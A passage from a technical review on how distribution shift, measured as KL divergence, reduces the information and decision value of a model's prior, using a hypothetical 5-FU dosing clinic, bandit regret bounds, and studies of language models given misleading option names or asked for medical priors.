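Shufaro and colleagues are right that a shift of 0.5 nats can halve the information in their 5-FU example, but their proof doesn't show it. They consider a prior with 1.6 nats and roughly estimate that its calibration data might undergo a shift of 0.5 nats. Their construction would need a shift of 0.8 nats to halve the information. They also mention a limit of 1.04 nats on what would remain, but that is 65% of the original. Mixing does show that 0.5 nats is enough. A model with 1.6 nats and evenly spread errors is right about 91% of the time, and making half of its recommendations random is a shift of 0.36 nats that leaves 0.45 nats, less than half of the original information.

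All of these shifts change the relation between the recommendation and the best dose. A shift of the same size that changes only how often each dose is best does much less harm. Suppose that one dose becomes the best for 47% of the clinic's patients, the other seven share the rest equally, and the model remains 85% accurate for every best dose. This is also a shift of 0.27 nats, but R falls only to 1.11 nats, partly because the best dose is now easier to guess without the model.

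*MMSE Bounds Under Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constraints on the Joint Input-Output Distribution* (2020) found a similar difference in the estimation of a signal from a noisy measurement. It compared an adversary who may change only the distribution of the signal with one who may also change how the measurement depends on the signal, within the same total divergence. The second adversary could increase the estimation error far more, because the estimate is much more sensitive to changes in the measurement.

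The same paper calls a divergence of 0.5 a "slight mismatch" and one of 5 severe. In the clinic, a shift of 0.5 nats could reduce accuracy from 85% to 37% and leave only 0.19 nats of information. How much a given shift matters therefore depends on the problem, and a clinic should convert it to a change in accuracy before deciding whether to worry.

### Total erasure and the order of the divergence

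If recommendations have nothing to do with the best option after the shift, Q is the product of a distribution over best options and a distribution over recommendations. The size of such a shift is

D(P‖Q) = R + D(P_B‖Q_B) + D(P_M‖Q_M),

where the last two terms measure the changes in how often each option is best and how often the model names it. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) uses the same decomposition for the recommendation side. Divergences are never negative, so total erasure takes at least R nats, and exactly R if neither frequency changes. The clinic's model would lose everything in a shift of 1.365 nats, with accuracy at 12.5%, the level of chance.

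Any shift smaller than R must therefore leave some information, though the amount can be very small. Even a small shift can make a prior useless if the prior had little information to start with. For example, a shift of 0.42 nats could erase all the information that the dosing equations of Shufaro and colleagues supply with a moderately precise blood test, but it would leave some in the clinic's model.

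These results use the divergence with the reference population first, D(P‖Q). In the other order, D(Q‖P), the clinic's shift is 0.337 nats instead of 0.270, and total erasure with unchanged frequencies takes 1.30 nats instead of 1.365. The order makes little difference here because the model already made every kind of error in the reference population.

If a model never erred on the reference population, the order of the divergence's arguments matters, because any new error makes D(Q‖P) infinite. With the reference population first, as in D(P‖Q), the general rule in *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) gives −ln q, where q is the probability that the model is still right. If the model begins to err in 1% of cases, this divergence is only 0.01 nats.

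The information lost is not a fixed multiple of the size of the shift, with both measured in nats. At an error rate of 1%, R falls from 2.079 to 2.004 nats, a loss of 0.075, which is 7.5 times the size of the shift measured with the reference population first. At an error rate of 0.1%, both are tiny, but the loss is almost ten times the size of the shift.

An infinite divergence may also be due more to the sample than to the model. A clinic that finds no errors in 100 reference cases can't conclude that the true error rate is zero. If it enters zero in its table anyway, a single error among the new patients makes D(Q‖P) infinite.

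The order also affects methods that guard against the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that if the new distribution comes first, the method considers only distributions that give zero probability to anything impossible under the reference distribution. A clinic that used this method with a table of error-free recommendations would not be protected against new errors. If the reference distribution came first, the method would also consider distributions with new errors, even at a small distance.

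One version of the proof of Proposition 3 mistakenly puts the deployment distribution first. The value it gives, ½[ln K − H(M | B)], is correct only if the reference distribution comes first, as in the proposition. With the deployment distribution first, the construction would be a shift of 0.652 nats for the clinic, close to the 0.682 above, but an infinite shift for a perfect model.

### What must survive

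A clinic that relies on the prior needs to know the minimum information that will remain after any shift of a given size. Two known inequalities provide such a minimum.

Pinsker's inequality, stated for example in *Broadcast Congested Clique* (2019), turns a KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 )

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. If the clinic's shift is 0.01 nats, the probability of a correct recommendation can change by at most √0.005, or 7.1 percentage points.

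Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, then limit how far the conditional entropy can change. If the total variation distance is at most ε, and ε is no more than 1 − 1/K,

| H_P(B | M) − H_Q(B | M) | ≤ ε ln (K − 1) + h(ε),

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln (1 − ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. At ε = 0.071, the right-hand side is 0.138 + 0.255 = 0.393 nats for eight options. If each dose remains best equally often, H(B) is unchanged and the clinic keeps at least 1.365 − 0.393 = 0.97 nats.

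If the shift can also change how often each dose is best, H(B) can fall by up to the same 0.393 nats. The guarantee is then only 0.58 nats.

At 0.270 nats, ε is 0.368 and the two inequalities allow a loss of up to 1.373 nats. The clinic had slightly less information than that, so the inequalities don't guarantee that any remains. The argument from total erasure still shows that some does, and the argument from renumbering shows that at least 0.413 nats remain if each dose is still best equally often.

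The table compares the general guarantee with the true minimum for the clinic's model, under the same condition.

| Size of shift (nats) | Lowest possible accuracy | Lowest possible R (nats) | R guaranteed by the two inequalities (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83.4% | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 79.5% | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 71.6% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 0.126 | 62.3% | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 0.270 | 50.0% | 0.41 | 0 |

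A shift as small as 0.01 nats can erase 14% of the clinic's information. For small shifts, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the shift, so increasing the shift tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01 nats, causes about three times the loss. To reduce the possible loss to a tenth, a clinic would have to reduce the shift to about a hundredth of its size.

The general guarantee is too pessimistic for the clinic because it must also hold for models that started out perfect. Alhejji and Smith prove it by moving probability around in both distributions until one of them has no uncertainty left, without narrowing the entropy gap or increasing the distance, so the worst case starts from certainty. A perfect model that begins to err in a share ε of cases, with its errors spread evenly, reaches their limit exactly. The clinic's model was already uncertain, so further errors add less uncertainty. Pinsker's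 inequality adds little to the pessimism. Using the actual total variation distance in the running example, 0.35, instead of 0.368 would raise the guarantee only from zero to 0.04 nats.

One version of Shufaro and colleagues' appendix also contains a guarantee that, with K ≥ 12 options, at least half of the information survives if the shift is no larger than ½[R/(K ln K)]². For a perfect model with 12 options, this allows a shift of 0.0035 nats. If each option remains best equally often, Alhejji and Smith's bound raises this limit to about 0.15 nats. Few people would notice even that shift in practice, and applying either guarantee requires knowing the size of the shift.

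### Bounds for language models

In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025) derive similar bounds directly for language models that answer questions about images. They measure the mutual information between a query and the model's response, then subtract the mutual information between the query and a reference response to get what they call effective mutual information. They subtract because the amount of information available differs between fields, as it did between the collections of breast masses described earlier. They argue that if the raw mutual information falls from 2 for general queries to 1 for medical ones, nobody can tell whether the model has become half as good.

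Their main theorem limits how far this measure can fall when the queries change. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½D(P‖A) + ½D(Q‖A), which compares two distributions P and Q with their average A. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the divergence, and it never exceeds ln 2, so a new kind of error can't make it infinite. The limit is the sum of the square roots of the image and text divergences, multiplied by an entropy, plus a term for the difference between the model's responses and the reference responses.

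But this theorem assumes that the relation between a query and the right response stays the same, so it leaves out the conditional shifts that do the most harm in the clinic. A more general theorem covers them by adding, among other terms, four times the average fourth root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new distributions of the right response.

The fourth root makes this a very loose limit. For the clinic's shift, with the recommendation as the query and the best dose as the right response, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.073 nats and the term is 2.08 nats, more than all the information the model had. For the smaller fall in accuracy, from 85% to 79.5%, the term is 0.90 nats, while the two inequalities above limit the loss to 0.39 nats and the true loss is 0.19 nats.

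Oh and colleagues tested the simpler theorem on four versions of LLaVA, an open model that reads images and text. They created 34 artificial shifts by blurring or frosting the images, adding typos and replacing words. Another 27 shifts used harder images and translations of the questions into six other languages. The estimated fall in effective mutual information correlated with the theorem's estimated limit at 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the others, so the limit can help rank shifts by severity. The correlations don't show how close the limit is to the actual loss, which a clinic would need to know before relying on the information that remains.

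*Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) applies a bound of this type to models that speak as a given character. The bound's correlation with the measured loss was 0.63 when the users changed and 0.45 when the characters changed. It was also 0.45 when the combination of elements in the dialogue changed, but that result could more easily be chance (p = 0.078). For one small model based on Qwen3-4B, the bound hardly varied between shifts, ranging from 0.109 to 0.115 over four changes of user and one change of character.

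Both approaches require an estimate of how far the populations differ, but part of the difference may come from variables nobody recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) separates this part of a shift from the part that shows in observed variables. Established adjustment methods deal only with the observed part. Lin and colleagues instead calculate how badly a model could perform for a given strength of the omitted variables. In 5-FU dosing, an untested DPYD variant would be such a variable. Two populations could be alike in age, sex and body surface area but differ in how common the variant is. The clinic would then compute a shift near zero even though the recommendations had become much less reliable.

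Anyone who uses such a bound has to supply the strength of the omitted variables. They can assume this strength, but Lin and colleagues also show how to draw conclusions about it when correct answers from the new population are available. For the clinic, those answers would be the best doses for some of its new patients. Without any such answers, the clinic can't tell which row of the table above applies, even if it knows exactly how the patients differ in everything it has measured.

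## What an unrevised prior costs, once and over repeated decisions

A clinic that has not noticed the shift still takes a recommendation of dose 4 to mean an 85% chance that dose 4 is best. It gains much less than the 0.413 nats of information that remain, and it can do worse than if it had never consulted a model.

### A single decision

Usable information measures what the clinic gains by applying the unrevised prior. For each new patient, compare the probability that the clinic gave to the truly best dose with the probability it would have given that dose without the model, here one in eight. The average logarithm of this ratio is the usable information:

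U = Σ q(b, m) ln [ p(b | m) / q(b) ]

The letter q stands for the deployment population, and p(b | m) is the old reading of a recommendation. Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by q(b | m), the correct new reading, splits the sum in two:

U = Σ q(b, m) ln [ q(b | m) / q(b) ] − Σ q(b, m) ln [ q(b | m) / p(b | m) ]

The sum before the minus sign is the mutual information in the new population, which is the information that survived the shift. The sum after it is the KL divergence between the new and the old reading, averaged over recommendations. This loss from misreading is never negative, so an unrevised prior never yields more than the information that survived.

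As in the reference population, the ratio is 6.8 when the model is right and 0.1714 when it is wrong. Each now happens half of the time, so

U = 0.5 ln 6.8 + 0.5 ln 0.1714 ≈ 0.077 nats.

The identity gives the same result: 0.413 nats survive, and misreading the prior loses 0.337 of them. To put these numbers in terms of a bet, suppose that for each patient a gambler divides all her money among the eight doses in proportion to the prior, and a bookmaker pays eight times the stake on the best one. In the reference population her money typically grows 3.9-fold with each patient. In the new population it grows by 51% per patient if she revises the prior and by 8% if she doesn't.

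| Accuracy in the new population | Surviving information (nats) | Cost of misreading (nats) | Usable information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.365 | 0 | 1.365 |
| 70% | 0.885 | 0.072 | 0.813 |
| 60% | 0.628 | 0.183 | 0.445 |
| 50% | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.077 |
| 30% | 0.106 | 0.766 | −0.659 |
| 12.5% (chance) | 0 | 1.304 | −1.304 |

Each percentage point of lost accuracy removes about 0.037 nats of usable information, and none is left at an accuracy of 47.9%. Below that, the clinic's probabilities are worse by this measure than treating all eight doses as equally likely, even though a model at the threshold is still right almost four times as often as chance.

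This threshold rises with the model's accuracy in testing, because a clinic that trusts a model more loses more from each error. It is 33% for a model that was right 60% of the time in the reference population, and 68% for one that was right 99% of the time. If the clinic found no errors in testing and gave the other doses a probability of zero, the first error makes the usable information infinitely negative.

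At an accuracy of 30%, the recommended dose is still the best single guess, and better than a random pick, even though the usable information is negative. The harm comes from relying on the stated 85% in decisions that depend on how sure the clinic is.

Suppose that only the best dose succeeds, and that an extra blood test would identify it with certainty, at a cost equal to a fifth of the value of a successful treatment. Without a model, the clinic would test everyone and net 0.8 successes per patient. With the model in the reference population, it does better by skipping the test, because following the recommendation alone yields 0.85. If it doesn't revise its prior in the new population, it still skips the test and gets 0.5. That is 0.3 fewer successes per patient than with no model, even though the usable information is slightly positive. The sign of U describes the average quality of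 the probabilities, so a particular decision can be worse with the model even when U is positive.

### Advice that keeps its information and misleads

A recommendation can also keep all of its information and be useless to anyone who follows it literally. Suppose the new hospital's order form lists the eight doses in a different order, with none in its old position, and the clinic reads the model's answer as a position on the form. A recommendation of "4" now means a different dose than it did before, but always the same one. Someone who knew the new order could still identify the best dose from the recommendation 85% of the time, so R remains 1.365 nats.

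A clinic that gives the dose printed at position 4 is right only when one of the model's errors lands there, which happens 2.1% of the time. The clinic's usable information is −1.68 nats, lower than the −1.30 nats of a model that guesses at random. If the model were perfect, R would be at its maximum of 2.08 nats and the clinic would never be right.

Some of the information that survives a real shift may be useless to a decision-maker who does not know the pattern that carries it. The construction behind Proposition 3 left the clinic more information than randomness that affected all patients alike would have, because it preserved a learnable pattern. However, the usable information, U, is 0.031 nats in both cases. The old reading gives the same probability to every dose the model did not name, so U depends only on accuracy, and the extra pattern does not help a clinic that does not know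 about it.

### What a correct prior saves over many rounds

If the clinic sees outcomes, it can learn which dose suits a patient from that patient's treatment, and it could also learn how reliable the recommendations are from outcomes across many patients. If it never revises its prior, it learns only about the individual patient and gives each new patient's recommendation the same 85%. The standard results on regret cover one such patient over N treatment cycles and assume the learner starts with a correct prior.

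Russo and Van Roy (2016) proved the best-known upper bound for Thompson sampling. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, give the argument with its constants, for rewards between 0 and 1. It compares the regret a learner expects in a round with the information it gains in that round about which option is best. For Thompson sampling, the square of the expected regret is at most K/2 times the information. A round can be costly only if it also teaches the learner something. Over all rounds, the learner can't gain more than the entropy H it started with, and adding up the rounds gives

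regret ≤ √(K N H / 2).

A recommendation lowers the starting entropy from H to H − R on average, and Shufaro and colleagues (2026) substitute H − R for H in the bound. For the clinic with eight doses and twelve cycles, the limit on lost successes is 10.0 without a model, 5.9 with the model in the reference population, and 8.9 with it in the new population if the clinic reads the recommendations correctly. These limits are loose. If the best dose succeeds only 20 percentage points more often than the others, the clinic can't lose more than 2.4 successes over twelve cycles, whichever doses it chooses.

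The bound is more useful for comparing how long learning takes. Under the bound, bringing average regret per round below a target ε requires K(H − R)/(2ε²) rounds, which is proportional to the residual entropy, H − R. A learner without the prior therefore needs H/(H − R) times as many rounds. In the clinic's reference population this ratio is 2.079/0.715, or 2.9, so the recommendation reduces the number of rounds by about two thirds. After the shift, provided that the clinic revises its prior, the ratio is 2.079/1.666, or 1.25, and the reduction is a fifth.

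These ratios would be exact only if no learner could do much better than the upper bound. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro and colleagues proved a lower bound that scales as √(K N H / ln K), with an unspecified constant factor. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone with little information can identify the right one of many options. A learner who can't yet identify the best option must often choose a worse one and lose reward. The proof assumes that the learner has not already settled on the best option, and the 2026 version covers only long series of rounds and the hardest problem for each learner.

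Besides their constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(ln K), which is 1.44 for eight options and 2.63 for a thousand. This factor is squared when the bounds are converted to numbers of rounds, so for eight options the true ratio could be about twice or half H/(H − R), even if the constants were equal. That uncertainty is larger than the entire effect of a ratio of 1.25. Shufaro and colleagues concede that a difference of one treatment cycle is too small for their bounds to resolve. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is not, because extra information cannot hurt a learner who makes the best use of it.

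None of this applies directly to an unrevised prior. The upper bound requires that Thompson sampling choose each option with the true probability that it is best, given everything observed. Replacing R in the formula with the usable information would give a ratio of 1.04, but no theorem justifies that replacement.

### What a wrong prior adds

For a given best dose and recommendation, the clinic behaves the same way in both populations. The only change is that the recommendation is wrong for 50% of patients instead of 15%, so average regret per patient can rise by at most 35% of the most that one patient can lose. With twelve cycles and a gap of 20 percentage points between the best dose and the others, one patient can lose at most 2.4 successes, so average regret can rise by at most 0.84 successes.

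Cai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, using Pinsker's inequality to turn the KL divergence between the true prior and the learner's prior into an upper bound on the extra regret per round. For the clinic, the divergence is the 0.337 nats lost to misreading in the single decision. The bound is therefore √(0.337/2), or 0.41 of the largest possible loss per round, compared with the exact value of 0.35. It does not shrink as the number of rounds grows. Cai and colleagues assume that the options are independent and sum the divergence over them, but the clinic has exactly one best dose, so the calculation here uses only the divergence of the whole prior.

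A stricter comparison is with a learner who has the correct prior in the same population. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, show that Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

2H² · TV · B

less than Thompson sampling with the right one. In this formula H is the number of rounds, not an entropy. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, and B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two options.

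The H² comes from multiplying two bounds that are each proportional to H. In each round, the two learners' choices differ with average probability at most 2TV, so the probability that their histories differ at all over H rounds is at most 2H · TV. Once the histories differ, the learner with the wrong prior may lose up to B in each of the H rounds.

For twelve cycles the limit is 288 × TV × B, but no learner can lose more than 12 × B, so the limit is informative only if the total variation distance is below 1/24. For the clinic, that means a fall in accuracy of less than 4.2 percentage points. If accuracy fell from 85% to 84% and the gap between doses were 20 points, the clinic could lose at most 0.58 successes per patient. For the fall to 50%, the formula gives about 101 × B, which is uninformative because it exceeds 12 × B. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the dependence on the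 square of the number of rounds is unavoidable in the worst case, but their worst case has many more options than rounds, while the clinic has eight doses and twelve cycles.

Averages over a population don't show what happens to the patients for whom the prior is wrong. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) fix one true state and study how regret depends on p, the prior probability the learner gave that state. With two options and two possible states, regret over T rounds grows at most like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p)T) when p is close to one. Liu and Li construct problems that reach both limits, up to constant factors.

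Their proof tracks the inverse of the probability that the learner gives to the truth. The expected value of this inverse stays the same as the learner sees more outcomes. In most runs the inverse falls towards one as the learner becomes more certain of the truth, so in a few runs it must rise far above its starting value. In those runs, early bad luck has almost convinced the learner that the truth is false, and the learner rarely tries the option that would correct this belief.

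When the model is wrong, the clinic has given the best dose a probability of 2.1%, compared with 12.5% without a model. If regret also scaled with √(1/p) for eight doses, the worst-case regret for such a patient would be 2.4 times as high as without the model. This estimate is rough because Liu and Li's upper bounds cover only two options, and their worst case for a small p needs at least 1/p rounds, about 47 for this patient. They find that EXP4, which does not use Bayesian updating, has almost the same worst-case dependence on its starting weights, so the problem is not limited to Thompson sampling.

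### How long a confident error lasts

The burn-in cost is the regret that a learner suffers before outcomes overturn a confident but wrong prior. In Proposition 2 of their 2026 paper, Shufaro and colleagues derive a minimum for it:

burn-in cost ≥ [ (1 − δ)L₀ + 2 ln (1/(2.4δ)) − 1 ] / [ 4 ln ((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)) ]

Δ is the difference in success rate between the best option and the recommended one, and δ is the error rate allowed in the learner's final choice of the best option. L₀ is the logarithm of the ratio of the recommended option's prior probability to the best option's. In the paper's example, the prior puts 80% on the wrong dose out of eight, so L₀ = ln 28, or 3.33. With a gap of 0.2 and an allowed error rate of 1%, the minimum loss is 6.02 successes, or about 30 choices of the inferior dose.

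Most of this total comes from requiring 99% certainty. A learner with no initial preference (L₀ = 0) would still need 3.98 successes, so the wrong prior adds only about two. If the learner accepts an error rate of 10%, the total falls from about 30 choices to 15.

The formula's figure of 30 is the average of two lower bounds in the proof. The learner needs at least 14 inferior choices on average before it stops preferring the wrong dose, and at least 46 to become 99% certain. The bound of 46 holds with or without a prior, so 14 is the better measure of the harm from the prior in this example.

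For the clinic's prior of 85%, the corresponding minimum is 16 choices, and the actual number is probably higher. Suppose the best dose succeeds 60% of the time and the recommended one 40%. Each cycle on the recommended dose provides, on average, 0.081 nats of evidence against it. The prior favours the recommended dose over the best one by 3.68 nats, so cancelling that advantage takes about 45 cycles, far more than the twelve in a course of treatment.

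A larger difference between doses takes far fewer cycles to detect. If the best dose succeeds 80% of the time and the recommended one 20%, each cycle supplies 0.83 nats of evidence, and four or five cycles are enough. Confidence in the wrong dose matters less than one might expect, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the prior odds. With a gap of 0.2, raising the prior on the wrong dose from 85% to 99% increases the estimate from 45 cycles to 81.

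The burn-in loss recurs for every patient who receives a wrong recommendation. Out of 1,000 patients, 150 receive one in the reference population and 500 in the new population. Each of those 500 starts with the same unrevised 85% prior. With a gap of 0.2 and twelve cycles, the maximum loss from wrong recommendations rises from 360 successes to 1,200.

### Losses that end and losses that do not

A learner that predicts outcomes but doesn't choose the options loses a limited amount by starting from the wrong prior. Suppose an assistant predicts whether each cycle will succeed while doctors choose the doses without consulting it. It knows how often each dose succeeds for each kind of patient, but it starts from the unrevised prior. Summed over all of a patient's cycles, its log loss is on average at most 0.337 nats higher than that of an assistant with the right prior. This limit is the same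 for 12 cycles as for 12,000, because the distributions of outcomes under the two priors can't differ more than the priors do.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) extends this reasoning to trained predictors that learn from many kinds of task at once, as language models do. These predictors only approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. The ideal predictor starts with a weight w for each task. A trained predictor differs from it by at most η bits of KL divergence, summed over a whole sequence.

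Li and Teng find that if no task becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the total squared prediction error is of order log C + Cη. In the clinic, patients with a wrong recommendation become 3.3 times as common, so C would be 3.3 and log₂ C about 1.7 bits. The total stays finite however long the sequence is, so the average error per prediction shrinks towards zero.

A finite total can still be very large for a rare task. For a single task of weight w, the limit is about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w). If w were 1/10,000 and the trained predictor were only 0.1 bits from the ideal (η = 0.1), the limit would be about 15 for the ideal predictor, and the approximation could add about 1,100.

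Li and Teng show that such a penalty can occur. They change the ideal predictor only after one rare opening sequence, where they replace its next predictions with coin tosses. This hardly affects the average score, because the opening almost never occurs, but in one particular task it always occurs. A predictor can therefore score well on average in the reference population and still make a long run of errors in a population that the training text rarely described.

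Even this guarantee no longer holds when the learner chooses actions, because its choices determine what it observes. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Training does not constrain the model's predictions for actions that never occur in the training data. If the model overestimates the reward of some of these actions, a planner that maximises predicted reward will tend to choose them.

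Suwandi's bound on the error in predicted total reward has two terms. The first is the probability that the agent enters a situation that occurs more than c times as often for the agent as in the training data. The second is √((ln 2)cη/2), which is about 0.06 of the reward range for c = 10 and η = 0.001 bits. If the agent always enters situations missing from the training data, the first term is one and the bound allows any error.

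A learner that is too optimistic about an action can correct itself after disappointing outcomes, but one that is too pessimistic may never try the action and so see no outcomes to learn from. Cai and colleagues give an example in which this causes Thompson sampling to lose a constant amount per round. In a simple version, the learner knows that a safe option succeeds half of the time. A risky option's success rate is either 75% or 25%, with equal probability, but the learner wrongly believes that the chance of it being 75% is only 1/T², where T is the number of rounds.

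Thompson sampling tries the risky option only when it draws the good case from its beliefs. With 1,000 rounds, the prior probability of the good case is one in a million, so the chance that the learner ever tries the risky option is at most one in 1,000. Results from the safe option give no information about the risky one, so the learner's belief does not change. In half of all problems it loses 0.25 successes per round. Averaged over all problems, the loss is about 125 successes in 1,000 rounds, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

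The example requires a prior that becomes more extreme as the series gets longer. With a fixed prior that gives every possibility some probability, Thompson sampling eventually tries the risky option often enough to correct its belief. Cai and colleagues point out that this is why classical guarantees, where the problem stays fixed as the series gets longer, look much more reassuring than worst-case results, where each length has a new and harder problem. A clinic with a limited number of cycles may run out of them before the belief is corrected. If it gives a dose a 2.1% probability of being the best choice, it initially tries that dose about once in 47 cycles. If the prior gives a possibility a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule cannot raise it, whatever the clinic observes.

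How quickly a decision-maker can correct a wrong prior depends on what the chosen option reveals. In the burn-in example, the clinic expects the recommended dose to succeed 60% of the time and observes 40%, so each cycle on that dose is evidence against the prior. If the clinic is right about the recommended dose but wrongly believes that another dose is worse, the outcomes match its expectations and it sees no sign of the error. Liu and Li's worst case for a poor prior has the same structure, with one option whose success rate is known to be one half and a better one that the learner believes to be worse.

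A good prior is valuable because it also leads the learner to avoid unpromising options. Cai and colleagues show that if an option's probability of being best is below 1/T, Thompson sampling with a correct prior chooses it less than once on average in T rounds. A learner with thousands of options and few rounds can do well only by ignoring most of the options, but a wrong prior makes it ignore good ones just as readily.

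Without feedback, a decision-maker can't correct even an error that outcomes would reveal at once. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro and colleagues show that if a learner gains no information, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A clinic that follows the recommendations and never measures patients' exposure to the drug gives the wrong dose to 500 of every 1,000 new patients, and that rate doesn't fall as it treats more of them. When a patient faces a decision only once, feedback comes too late to help that patient. If the first dose causes fatal toxicity, the outcome protects the next patient only if somebody uses it to revise the prior.

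## Tests of language model priors under changed conditions

Real models have shown losses similar in size to those in the invented clinic example. Researchers have swapped the names of options, altered the answers to medical questions, and compared guidelines from different years and countries. Their studies report accuracy, regret or similar scores, and none measures a shift between populations as a KL divergence. When a study reports accuracy on questions with a fixed number of answers, the earlier formulas can roughly convert it into nats.

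### Misleading names for the options

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had three language models choose among three options over ten rounds. The best option always gave 75 points, the middle one 50 and the worst 25, so one try was enough to learn an option's value. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had picked each option and its average reward so far.

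Only the names of the options differed between conditions. Some were random strings such as "f4tjo5", and others were ranks such as "Highest Reward". A third set allowed an informed guess, as when a model playing a farmer chose between productive grassland, rocky hills and an arid desert. The best option had the most promising name in the helpful condition, but swapped names with the worst option in the misleading condition.

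The table gives regret as a share of the largest possible loss, which is 500 points over ten rounds. An algorithm that ignores names tries each option once and then keeps choosing the best. It loses 75 points, a regret of 0.15.

| Model | Task | Names | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | abstract | ranks | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | farm | descriptions | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
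| OLMo-3.1-32B | clothing | ranks | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | farm | descriptions | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | abstract | ranks | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | farm | descriptions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | clothing | descriptions | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With misleading ranks in the clothing task, OLMo chose the worst option in every round of all ten runs. Pleasant or unpleasant names, such as "excellent" and "awful", usually had a weaker effect. Ten runs per condition are too few to establish small differences, but chance can't explain a change from 0.00 to 1.00.

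Swapping the names is an extreme conditional shift. The option called "Highest Reward" goes from always being the best to never the best, so the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. The names still keep all of their information (ln 3, or 1.10 nats), as with the hospital's reordered list of doses. All of the regret comes from misreading them.

Unlike the clinic with the unrevised prior, these models saw the outcome of every choice they made. This feedback helped little because a payout of 25 doesn't reveal that another option pays 75. Over ten rounds, Qwen tried an average of 1.7 of the three options in the abstract task with misleading ranks. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payout, so that the options paid −25, −50 and −75, Qwen's regret in this condition fell from 0.79 to 0.17. OLMo's regret in the clothing task fell from 1.00 to 0.38. The differences between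 the options had not changed, but the models apparently treated a negative payout as a failure and tried another option.

A decision-maker with good reason to trust the names would start with the most promising one, so Austin and colleagues are too strict in treating any influence of the names as a departure from correct behaviour. Gemini's written reasoning is harder to defend in one run where it had to recommend shirts to a customer in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had earned a reward of 25 and a T-shirt 50, while the untried tank top would have earned 75. Gemini rejected the tank top as the worst choice for the cold and then returned to the flannel shirt, even though the T-shirt had earned more.

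Gemini's better results may reflect longer reasoning as well as a better model, since it could reason at any length before choosing, while Qwen and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens. Its advantage also may not hold in larger problems. With five options and misleading ranks in the abstract task, Gemini's regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five options on average.

Austin and colleagues also tested a prompt warning that names may mislead, both alone and with an instruction to explore. In the abstract task with misleading ranks, the warning reduced Qwen's regret from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding the instruction reduced it to 0.25. With helpful ranks, the two together raised regret from 0.00 to 0.17. By these figures, using both lowers expected regret if the chance that the names mislead is above about 23%. Random names would have been better still for Qwen, with a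 regret of 0.16 in either case.

The warning alone is unreliable. In the farm task with misleading descriptions, it raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45. In the clothing task with misleading ranks, it reduced OLMo's regret only from 1.00 to 0.87, while adding the instruction reduced it to 0.25. Random names would not have solved OLMo's problem, because it hardly explored even with them.

### Priors for real patients and survey respondents

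Researchers have also elicited priors for the parameters of statistical models from language models and used them to analyze data from real patients. The main question is whether these patients differed from those described in the language model's training data.

In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B for priors on the number of adverse events per patient in a prostate cancer trial. Their data covered 468 control group patients at 125 sites. The statistical model gives each site its own rate of adverse events, and the language models supplied priors for the two parameters that describe how these rates vary. Arai and colleagues compared the results with those of a published prior by repeatedly fitting the model on four fifths of the sites and testing it on the rest.

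The score is the average log probability, in nats, that the fitted model gave to each patient's number of events. The best elicited prior scored −3.842 and the published one −3.963, a gain of 0.12 nats per patient. In the paper's table, the elicited priors from five of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting did better than the published prior, one tied and six did worse, although the paper says that all of them beat it.

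The claim that 80% of the data suffice rests on an even smaller difference. The score was −4.093 with the best kind of elicited prior and 80% of the training patients, and −4.103 with the published prior and all of the patients. The difference is 0.01 nats, while each score had a standard deviation of more than 0.1 across repetitions. The paper gives no score for the published prior with 80% of the patients. The last fifth of the patients made no measurable difference with the elicited prior (−4.093 against −4.094), and the same might be true with the published one. The result therefore doesn't show that the elicited prior could replace 66 patients, as the paper suggests it could.

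The study also does not test a change of population. The test sites belonged to the same trial as the training sites, so any shift between them was probably small. The trial's data are on a public platform, and the published prior comes from a 2021 analysis of the same data, so the language models' training data may have included information about this trial. However, a prompt that named the disease did worse than a general prompt in four of six comparisons, which suggests that knowledge of the disease did not improve the priors.

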